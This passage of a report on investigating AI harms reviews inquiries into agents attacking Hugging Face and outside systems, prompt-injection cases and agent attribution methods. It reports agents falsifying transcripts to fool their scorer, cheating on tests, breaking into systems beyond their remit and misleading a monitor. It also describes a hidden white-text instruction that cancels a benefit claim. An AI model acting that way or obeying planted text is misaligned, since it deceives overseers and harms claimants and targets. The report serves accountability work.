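The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of them, about 7%, that agents had falsified parts of the record. The falsified entries were small, obvious tests. The researchers could not rule out subtler ones, so 7% is a minimum. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning showed that the falsification was meant to fool the program that scored their work, not human investigators.

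This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a company's log as the best available evidence. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. A log can therefore be inaccurate about what an agent did even if the company hasn't altered it. A monitor should compare important entries with records that the agent couldn't reach. In this case, some of Hugging Face's own logs might have been suitable.

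The investigators also couldn't read most of the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average was two million tokens, or around 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript, and about 70 years of full-time work for all 1,300.

They therefore used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the transcripts and write summaries, which came to well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that it made errors they didn't catch for some time. They spot-checked its work but could not be confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

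Human Rights Watch trains its interpreters to translate an interview word for word so that the researcher can ask follow-up questions. GPT-5.6 Sol chose what to pass on, which gave it much more influence than an interpreter has. A human rights mission would also try not to use an interpreter from the unit it was investigating. The investigators had so much text to read that they had little choice but to use AI. But if the terms allowed it, a future inquiry could have another company's model read the same transcripts, and have people read a random sample of passages in full to estimate how often each model was wrong.

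### Whether the terms were good enough

UN human rights experts who visit a country ask its government for freedom of movement, private contact with witnesses, and an assurance that nobody will suffer for talking to them. Organisations such as Amnesty and Human Rights Watch decide for themselves what to investigate and publish.

| Term | Normal for a human rights mission | The inquiry at OpenAI |
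|---|---|---|
| Dates and questions | The investigators choose | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions |
| Evidence | The investigators choose what to look at, where they can get access | OpenAI supplied the data and added more on request |
| Interviews | Victims, witnesses and the accused | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Money | Nothing from the accused | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use |
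| Publication | The accused can reply but not edit | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

The limits on the questions were probably the most damaging. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the agents had penetrated the company's own systems. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after July 13, but both were out of scope.

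OpenAI also asked whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer was partly yes, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it also suits OpenAI because it puts some of the blame on a flawed test.

OpenAI's power to redact departs most clearly from human rights practice, where the accused has only a right of reply. The investigators' private report included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They had the right from the start to describe the general terms of the inquiry. They also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

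Critics objected that three people and six days were far too few, and that an inquiry should not be called independent if the company can edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. Some wanted a body more like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel companies to provide evidence after a plane crash. The board lets manufacturers help establish the facts but excludes them from its analysis. By that standard, it was acceptable for OpenAI to help with the data but not to control publication.

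Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of the criticism. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and argue that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming and that the inquiry set a good precedent.

Other organisations have accepted similar compromises for access. The International Committee of the Red Cross visits prisoners in many countries and usually reports what it finds only to the authorities, because publishing could lead them to refuse future visits. But it doesn't present its visits as a public assessment of the prison. The OpenAI inquiry was meant both to preserve a working relationship and to inform the public, and readers can't tell which sentences would have been different without the first aim.

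Cotra (2026) defends the report better in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can judge their work. She concedes that the team did not publish the prompts it gave its AI readers, but says that if you read carefully, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". That is an overstatement, because she has seen the transcripts and her readers have seen only extracts. But the report discloses its limits in unusual detail, and most of the criticisms above rely on facts that the investigators themselves published.

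The report is good evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, and considerably better than OpenAI's account alone would have been. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because the investigators had agreed not to examine them.

### Anthropic's review of its own transcripts

A company investigating itself can use methods that no visiting investigator has yet been able to use. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company's researchers could rerun the models from different points in the transcripts, examine their internal activity and look for causes in the training data.

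A company's first account may still be too generous. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents it had found as closer to operational failures, because its models had been connected to the internet by mistake and appeared to think that the real targets were part of a simulation. The company later withdrew that explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

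Withdrawing the claim made Anthropic look worse, which is a reason to believe the correction. Anthropic's conclusion that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use is more convenient for the company, so it needs more outside checking. Anthropic published the full transcript of the incident that worried it most, which other researchers can examine.

Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which was about to begin its own investigation. The company's earlier search had missed it, and METR's request for records revealed this before METR published anything.

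In the wider scan that followed, a filter flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A process that catches only 80% of serious incidents would still have a 41% chance of catching all four (0.8⁴). Anthropic also found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Claude's reviews in the wider scan might have had the same weakness.

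Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks for the outside investigation, gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the dates of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information. These terms were much closer to those of a human rights mission than OpenAI's.

### Greater access and what investigators can publish

The terms for outside reviewers have changed quickly. When METR (2025) reviewed some of OpenAI's safety experiments, a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval for what it published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. That October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on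 independent evaluators* (2026) also states that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is hard to meet when the company controls the access an evaluator needs.

Investigators with closer access to a company can leave readers with less evidence to check. A METR team spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe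 what it had left out. Although METR had far more time, readers have to trust its judgement much more than in the OpenAI inquiry.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

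A small human rights group is unlikely to get eleven weeks inside an AI company, but it might get two days in a welfare office. Before going, the monitor should get written agreement that she can speak to caseworkers alone, describe the terms of the visit, and report any information that the office asks her to remove. She should also insist on choosing the files herself. Suppose 34 of the 340 refusals contain a serious error. The office could pick 50 files that include none of the 34, but if she picks 50 at random, the chance of missing them all is about 0.3%.

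## Identifying which system acted and why

Technical attribution means finding out whether an AI system was involved in a harm, which model and version it was, and which part of the system or its surroundings produced the act. Legal responsibility is separate because it depends on what people and companies knew and what duties they had. A welfare office might be liable for its software's mistake even if nobody finds the fault, and the engineer who introduced the fault might not have broken any law.

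Spyware investigators have dealt with similar problems for years. Amnesty's work on Pegasus, a program that governments use to spy on phones, is probably the strongest precedent in human rights research.

### How Amnesty identified Pegasus

Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) describes how the organisation's Security Lab found traces left by Pegasus. NSO Group, the Israeli company that sells Pegasus, had claimed that it left none.

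iPhones record which programs have used the network. On the phone of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist, the browser's files showed a connection to a suspicious web address at 14:45:53 on February 11, 2019. Three seconds later, a program called "bh" used the network for the first time. The phone of Maati Monjib, a Moroccan activist, had also run "bh" immediately after visits to such addresses, and a copy of Pegasus that researchers had recovered in 2016 contained references to it. One close match in timing could be a coincidence. The same sequence on two phones, together with a match to a known copy of the spyware, is hard to explain in any other way.

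Amnesty also looked at the servers that delivered the spyware. NSO had configured them distinctively, so the Security Lab could scan the internet for others with the same configuration. It found 201 web domains this way, and about 500 more through further scans and registration patterns. The evidence from phones and servers is not completely independent, because investigators identified many of the spyware's programs by noticing that they ran just after contact with a known server. If they had listed a harmless server by mistake, they might have listed harmless programs too.

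Later versions of Pegasus deleted program names from one table in the phone's database to remove evidence of infection, but left the corresponding entries in another. Amnesty International found this mismatch only on phones with other signs of infection, so the mismatch itself became a sign of infection.

Amnesty published the 700 domains, the program names and a free tool for checking phones, which let others repeat its work. The accused can also learn from published evidence what to change. NSO had shut down many of its servers soon after Amnesty and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed them in August 2018.

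Citizen Lab then reviewed the method in *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021). It reported receiving backups of several phones, with no information about their owners, and confirming infections in four. Of the 45 program names in Amnesty's draft, 28 were also on a list Citizen Lab had compiled itself, and it had never seen any of the 45 in legitimate software. This last result is the most reassuring because it bears on how often the method would flag a clean phone, which four correct identifications can't show. Few human rights findings get this much outside checking, although the two groups had not worked in complete isolation because they had exchanged domain names in 2020.

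### Predator in Angola

Amnesty International's *Journalism under attack* (February 2026) shows that someone infected the iPhone of Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist, with Predator, spyware made by Intellexa. Cândido received a WhatsApp link on May 3, 2024 and appears to have opened it the next day. Phone records from May 4 show a program called "iconservicesagent" sending about 50 megabytes of data. A genuine part of the iPhone's software has the same name, but this program was running from a folder where Amnesty had previously found Predator. Intellexa now seems to vary the program's name, so an investigator who relied on a list of suspicious names could have missed it.

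Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) describes the use of Predator as conclusively established but does not attribute the attack to a particular government. Many related web domains imitated Angolan organisations, although some could have been meant for people in other Portuguese-speaking countries. A domain name can suggest who the targets were, but it is much weaker evidence of who chose them. Amnesty asked Intellexa what it knew and received no reply before publication. Amnesty's earlier *To Catch a Predator* (2025) identified a link sent to a Pakistani lawyer as a Predator link, partly from the server's technical behaviour, but also could not establish who the customer was.

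Investigators of AI systems often know which institution acted but not which system it used. For example, a tenant whose benefit claim is stopped knows which office stopped it, but not which model the office uses. Investigators might identify the model more easily from the office's contract with its supplier than through forensic work.

### Which parts of the method work for AI

Comparing the times in separate records works as well for an AI agent as for spyware. A second group can also review a sample without knowing what the first group concluded. Publishing indicators is harder, because the nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be the prompts that produce the harmful output, and the company could block those exact prompts without fixing the fault. A monitor could keep some of the prompts private and use them to test whether the fault has been fixed.

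Attribution is difficult mainly because a model's output rarely contains anything as distinctive as "bh". If a program name appears on 90% of infected phones and one in 10,000 clean ones, finding it multiplies the odds of infection by 9,000. If a stock phrase appears in 30% of letters written by a model and 10% of letters written by people, finding it only triples the odds that a model wrote the letter. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two kinds of evidence is realistic.

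Even when a monitor is certain which model wrote the letter, thousands of deployers may be using that model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from one release share the same version label and the same hash of the model's weights, which are its learned numbers. The label and hash are enough to identify the model for testing, but not to find out whose agent sent the letter.

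### The framework for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues propose a method, adapted from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, for working out why an agent caused harm. The method divides possible causes into three groups.

System factors are features that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, human feedback, training methods, system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok led the chatbot to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

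Contextual factors concern the particular use: how the user described the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received. An agent might have more access than its task needs, or read a web page where an attacker has planted instructions.

Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's behaviour. The agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose badly between possible actions, or carry out the chosen action incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues borrow these terms from psychology but don't assume that agents think like people.

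Investigators need three kinds of evidence to test these explanations. Activity logs contain the prompts, outside information, reasoning traces and actions. System documentation includes the version and a history of changes, and access to the system lets investigators replay the incident. Tool information covers each tool's capabilities, permissions and errors. The framework lists outside information, such as web pages, as evidence of contextual factors but not of cognitive errors. That seems too narrow, because an investigator can't show that an agent misread a page without knowing what was on it.

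The framework is more useful for listing explanations to rule out than for choosing between them, partly because its categories overlap, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation such as "the agent misunderstood the email" may also describe what went wrong without explaining why it happened.

### A cancelled benefit claim

Suppose a welfare office asks a tenant for proof of her rent. Her landlord, who wants the flat back, emails her a statement, and she forwards it to the office at 11:20. The landlord has used white text on a white background below the figures to tell any AI system that the tenant has moved out and wants to withdraw her claim. At 11:24 the office emails her a notice that it has cancelled the claim "at your request".

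A monitor who has only the tenant's copies of the two emails can show, once she has authenticated them, that the statement contained the hidden sentence when the tenant forwarded it and that the cancellation came four minutes later. If the cancellation were unrelated to the email and equally likely to arrive at any moment in 20 eight-hour working days, the chance of it arriving in those four minutes would be 4 in 9,600, or one in 2,400.

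The timing is good evidence that the email led to the cancellation, but a clerk could have opened it and acted within four minutes. The reason on the notice is better evidence that software was involved, because the tenant never asked to withdraw and a clerk looking at the statement on a screen would not have seen the white text. Still, a clerk might have picked the wrong reason from a menu, or an AI tool might have summarised the email for a clerk who then cancelled the claim. The monitor could therefore write that software probably read the hidden sentence, but not that an agent cancelled the claim.

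She could go further only with records from the office or its suppliers.

| Possible cause | Group | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter for planted instructions was missing, switched off or ineffective | System factor | The filter's log and the history of changes |
| The system prompt told the agent to process withdrawals without checking them | System factor | The system prompt in use that day |
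| The agent could cancel claims without a clerk's approval | Contextual factor | The permissions on the benefits database |
| The hidden sentence reached the agent | Contextual factor | The log of the text it received |
| The agent mistook the sentence for the tenant's own request | Cognitive error (understanding) | A reasoning trace, and replays with the sentence reworded |
| The agent recognised the sentence as planted but obeyed it | Cognitive error (decision-making) | The same |

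The monitor should ask the office or a regulator to test the statement with and without the hidden sentence, on a copy of the system that can't change real claims. If the agent cancelled the claim in 46 of 50 runs with the sentence and none of 50 without it, the sentence was almost certainly the trigger. Pasting the statement into a public chatbot would show only whether the sentence works on that chatbot. Sending the office another planted instruction would test the right system, but it could affect a real claim and might be illegal.

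That result still wouldn't show that the sentence was the only cause. A working filter or a rule requiring a clerk's approval might also have prevented the cancellation. The monitor should report each condition she can establish, because a finding that mentioned only the landlord's trick or only the office's lack of an approval rule would help the other party avoid blame.

In 2025, security researchers found a similar weakness in a real product. Hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Even though the email and a working demonstration were available, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These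 two possibilities are the last two rows of the table.

The model provider may also delete its records before the monitor can request them. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. If a tenant first noticed the cancellation when her next rent payment failed, the model provider might already have deleted its copy.

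### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent's owner disclosed its instructions after it had published a post attacking a stranger. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting library for the Python programming language, had rejected a small change to the library. The change came from an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account's agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published the post, which ran to about 1,100 words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had rejected the code because he didn't welcome AI contributors.

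Before the owner came forward, there was evidence that an AI system was involved. Willison (2026) noticed that the proposed code looked AI-generated and that the account's profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which users of the agent software OpenClaw often display. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used GitHub's public records to show that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

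Nobody works at regular intervals for 59 hours, so software was almost certainly running the account. But a person could have sent the agent an instruction during the eighth hour, and the activity records would look much the same. People had also pretended to be AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, so the investigators were right to consider that someone might have staged the whole incident.

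Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if necessary, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test is sensible and easy for other investigators to copy, but it only proves that the person who replies controls the account now, not who controlled it on the day of the attack.

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment". The owner said it ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and used several models from different companies. The owner also published SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. In that file, the agent was described as a "scientific programming God", and its instructions were to have strong opinions, not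 to stand down and not to be an asshole.

The disclosure pointed to a plausible system factor, because an agent with those instructions might well respond aggressively to a rejection. It also pointed to a contextual factor, because the owner reported giving the agent little supervision and usually answering its messages about comments on its code with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and there was no sign of the elaborate prompts people use to get around a model's safeguards.

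The disclosure was less helpful in identifying the model. The owner had switched between several, and outsiders don't know which one wrote the post. Another researcher could run the published file on likely models, with and without the combative lines, but this would only show whether the file could produce such an attack.

The file's origin is also uncertain. OpenClaw's standard version lets an agent edit its own personality file, and the owner did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. In a later post, Shambaugh notes that some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI writing. The agent had published nearly the same text, without the last few lines. That is weak corroboration because the owner controlled the agent's blog and could have supplied both versions.

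The only evidence that the owner didn't order the attack is his own denial and circumstantial details such as the agent's later apology. An owner who had ordered it would also have good reason to deny it. His statement contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". He probably left out a "not", since everything around it is a denial, but a monitor should ask him before quoting a corrected version.

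Shambaugh estimated a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, a 20% probability that its owner directed it, and a 5% probability that a person was pretending to be an AI. He listed the evidence for each possibility, so readers can dispute specific points. Under the standards of proof suited to these claims, his estimates would support a finding that the agent probably acted on its own, but they fall short of clear and convincing evidence. He had no record of the agent's activity outside GitHub. The messages between the owner and the agent could settle whether the owner ordered the attack, and copies may have survived on the owner's machine or in the model companies' logs.

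### Tracing an agent to its owner

Shambaugh depended on the owner coming forward. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find an owner who doesn't. Neither the agent's victim nor the company that hosts the model can identify the owner alone. The victim can see what the agent did but not whose account it used, and the company has logs linked to an account but doesn't know what the agent did elsewhere. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the source.

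The proposed solution is to put a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference number in a reply to its message. The agent passes the text to its model, and the company hosting the model searches its logs from a narrow period for the canary. Any long enough passage will work if nobody else sent it to a model at around the same time. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh's comment rejecting the code might therefore have worked as a canary after the event, provided the agent had read it in full and the logs still existed.

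An owner who wants to stay hidden can strip out reference numbers or have software rephrase everything before the model receives it. To get around this, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary features that the agent needs to do its job, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking. A combination may be rare even if each feature is common. If five features each appear independently in 10% of conversations, all five will appear together by chance in one conversation in 100,000. With 50,000 conversations active at the time, a search requiring all five would produce an average of 0.5 false matches. A search requiring at least four would still find the right conversation if one feature had been lost, but it would produce about 23 false matches.

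The company therefore has to review the candidates before acting against anyone. It would also search many uninvolved customers' conversations, which intrudes on their privacy even if nobody outside the company sees the results. Chocron and colleagues would let only authorised bodies, such as police or platforms' abuse teams, make requests, so a human rights group would need one of them to make a request on its behalf. The method can't find someone who runs a model on their own computer, because no outside company has a log.

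Another approach is to give every agent an identifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique identifiers that others can verify, along with permissions that expire and that an agent can't transfer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each running copy should have its own identifier, because copies of the same model share its name. Shambaugh could then have reported the agent's identifier to whoever kept the register and asked them to contact the owner.

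Someone would have to run that register, and websites would have to check the numbers. An owner planning an attack could omit the identifier or steal somebody else's, and a stolen one might lead investigators to an innocent person. The register would also be sensitive, because a government might want to know, for example, which journalist is using an agent to collect documents about it. It would therefore be safer if the number itself revealed nothing and only a court or independent body could look up the name. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that identity schemes for agents were still at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

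### Logs that reveal tampering

An investigator who knows whose agent acted still needs a reliable record of what it did. One proposal is to chain log entries by putting in each a hash of the one before. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. Whoever controls the log could still rewrite the whole chain, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that this is detectable only if an earlier hash is stored somewhere they can't change. The welfare office could send the day's last hash to a regulator every night.

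This logging requires little computing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system designed to add less than a thousandth of a second per event, and *Right to History* (2026) cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed about three kilobytes of proof. Protecting privacy is more difficult, because permanent records of benefit claims could include details of people's health and debts. The design in *aiAuthZ* lets an organisation erase personal details and keep the chain intact, but investigators would also lose access to those details.

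More seriously, a chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A chained log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software exposed all 28. Zhao therefore recommends a second record that the agent doesn't write. In the tenant's case, the office's mail server and benefits database could each provide one. If the database shows 41 cancellations on a day when the agent's log shows 40, the monitor can ask about the claim missing from the log.

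A second record also makes it easier to check a deployer's public claims. Suppose the office claims that a clerk approves every cancellation. The monitor can disprove this with one authenticated cancellation and a complete approval log that doesn't include it. To confirm the claim, she would need reliable evidence about every cancellation. If the approval log for the hour of a cancellation is missing, the clerk's approval may have been lost with it, so Zhao would treat the case as undecided and report the missing log as a separate failure.

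## Linking the system to the harm and to those responsible

An investigator may know which system produced an output without knowing whether the output caused harm or who should be held responsible. She might conclude from a chat log that a chatbot's advice made a patient stop his medication, but the log won't show whether the company could have prevented this. An internal memo might show that managers ignored a known fault, even though that fault did not contribute to the harm in his case.

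### But-for causes, contributing causes and raised risk

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. The chatbot's advice was a but-for cause of the brother stopping his tablets if he would have kept taking them without that advice.

A contributing cause played a real part in the harm alongside other causes, whether or not the harm depended on it. Suppose the brother read the same advice from a chatbot and on a forum on the same evening, and either alone would have persuaded him to stop. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have persuaded him anyway, but it would be strange to conclude that neither contributed. California juries usually consider whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct normally fails this test if the harm would have happened anyway, except when two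 causes were each enough to produce it.

Raised risk means the harm became more likely, and investigators normally have to compare groups to show it. Suppose 10,000 patients ask a chatbot about stopping a drug and get a neutral answer, and 20 of them stop within a month. The chatbot tells another 10,000 similar patients to stop, and 50 do. The advice accounts for about 30 of the 50, so there is roughly a 60% chance that it made the difference for any one of the 50. If only 30 of the advised patients had stopped, the advice would account for 10 of them, or 33%. It would still have raised the risk by half, but a monitor using the balance of probabilities could not write that it made a particular patient stop.

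On this calculation, the chance passes 50% only when the advice more than doubles the risk. But the calculation leaves out patients who would have stopped later that month anyway and stopped sooner because of the advice. This omission matters most when the harm is a death, because bringing a death forward is a grave harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, used ChatGPT regularly from September 2024, at first for schoolwork, until his suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices and quote many of them in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025).

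If the quotations are fair, the log establishes a lot about what ChatGPT told Adam. He wrote repeatedly about suicidal thoughts and earlier attempts. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT replied that it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. He later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

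That last exchange is the best evidence for a but-for claim, because a different reply might have brought in someone who could help. It still isn't proof, since Adam might have hidden the sign anyway, or his family might have missed it.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. The Raines' own filing quotes Adam saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history makes a but-for claim harder to prove, but it doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Bad advice may harm a vulnerable person more easily, and the company's own records may have shown that Adam was vulnerable.

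The two sides' counts are less informative than they look. The Raines' lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users, and a reply that gave him a crisis line could also count as a mention. The 100 messages recommending help that the other side counted could be a small share of the replies he received, and other replies might have undone their effect. A monitor with the whole log could ask two clinicians to classify every reply to a message about suicide as protective, neutral or harmful, then publish the monthly totals.

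The Raines also allege that OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's instructions on self-harm on February 12, 2025, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The change may have caused the increase, or he may have used the chatbot more because he was getting worse. Data on other users could help separate these explanations, because a new instruction would affect many people at once, but only OpenAI has that data.

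One person's log also cannot establish that a system raises the risk of harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. This estimate measures how many people bring such thoughts to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT makes those thoughts worse.

A log also contains only what the user chose to type. Adam had mentioned a date in August, and the messages can't show everything that changed before April. Suicide researchers sometimes conduct a psychological autopsy, in which they interview relatives, friends and doctors and read medical records to reconstruct a person's last months. Human rights investigators already have most of the skills for this. The method's main weakness is that relatives know the outcome and may reinterpret earlier events to fit it.

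If the full log confirms the Raines' quotations, a monitor could reasonably write that ChatGPT's replies probably contributed to the danger Adam was in, but not that he would be alive without those replies.

### Other lawsuits and where they stand

More suits have followed. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarises seven that two campaign groups filed in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults. One of the groups, Tech Justice Law (2026), announced three more in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

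Some of the newer cases allow better tests of causation. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who survived a suicide attempt that followed a conversation with GPT-4o. Unlike Adam, he can explain how he understood the replies and what else was happening in his life. But he has a stake in the outcome, and people are often wrong about why they acted.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. This case resembles the brother's, and part of the causal chain is physical. Pharmacy records, a tablet count and blood tests might show whether she followed the schedule, and a neurologist could judge whether the reduction led to her death. Investigators would still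 need to find out whether she had already decided to stop taking the drug.

States have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida announced the first such case in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that these eight suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so a monitor should not count them as independent sources.

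The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how safe ChatGPT was. A state can often win a deception claim without proving that the product caused any particular death, so these suits may succeed without resolving causation. They may be most useful to a monitor for the internal documents they make public. OpenAI was still facing both state and private suits in mid-November 2026, and the plaintiffs' claims remain allegations.

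### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

Human rights organisations usually judge companies by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to avoid committing abuses themselves and to protect people from abuses by businesses, through laws, regulators and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims should have access to a remedy. The principles are not a treaty, so nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring them.

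A company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help provide a remedy. If it is only linked, it should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce the harm, but the principles don't require it to compensate anyone.

There is no sharp line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), a report on Facebook's role in Myanmar, includes a comment on this by John Ruggie, who wrote the principles. He described a continuum and listed three considerations: how far the business enabled, encouraged or motivated harm by someone else; whether it could or should have known about the harm; and how good its attempts to reduce the harm were. OECD guidance adds that a contribution must be substantial, not trivial.

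To link a software company to tenants losing their homes, a monitor has to show that the company's conduct played a part, that it knew or should have known of the risk, and that it did too little about it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Sales brochures, published test results and copies of complaints may be enough, whereas proof of intent would probably require internal messages.

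Courts have long taken a similar approach to states. In 1988 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Honduras responsible for the disappearance of Manfredo Velásquez, a student. It ruled that the motive of the official involved was irrelevant, and that a court could find a violation even if nobody knew who that official was. Genocide is an exception because it requires intent.

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, a software company uses it to build a tool for assessing benefit claims, and a welfare office buys the tool. A caseworker uses the tool to deny rent assistance to a tenant who was entitled to it.

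| Party | Likely finding | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare office | Caused the refusal, because the decision was legally its own | Very little, since buying a tool doesn't transfer the duty |
| Software company | Contributed, if its design made wrongful refusals likely | It may be only linked if the office changed the settings against its advice |
| Model developer | Directly linked through the sale | It contributed if it promoted the model for such decisions despite knowing that it made them badly |
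| Caseworker | Her act counts as the office's, since the principles don't cover individual employees | She may be personally responsible if she knew the claim was valid |

The government might also have failed in its duty to protect if it let companies sell such tools without any checks. One party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so a strong case against the software company is no defence for the office.

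The brother's case fits the principles less well, because Ruggie was describing harm that a third party commits. Here the company's own product gave the advice and the user acted on it. "Caused" may be the better word if the advice was decisive, and "contributed" if it was one influence among several.

A company may reply that the user broke its rules. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine violated its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Under the principles, such a rule is one attempt to reduce harm, and its value depends on whether the company enforced it. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age.

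### Amnesty's finding against Meta

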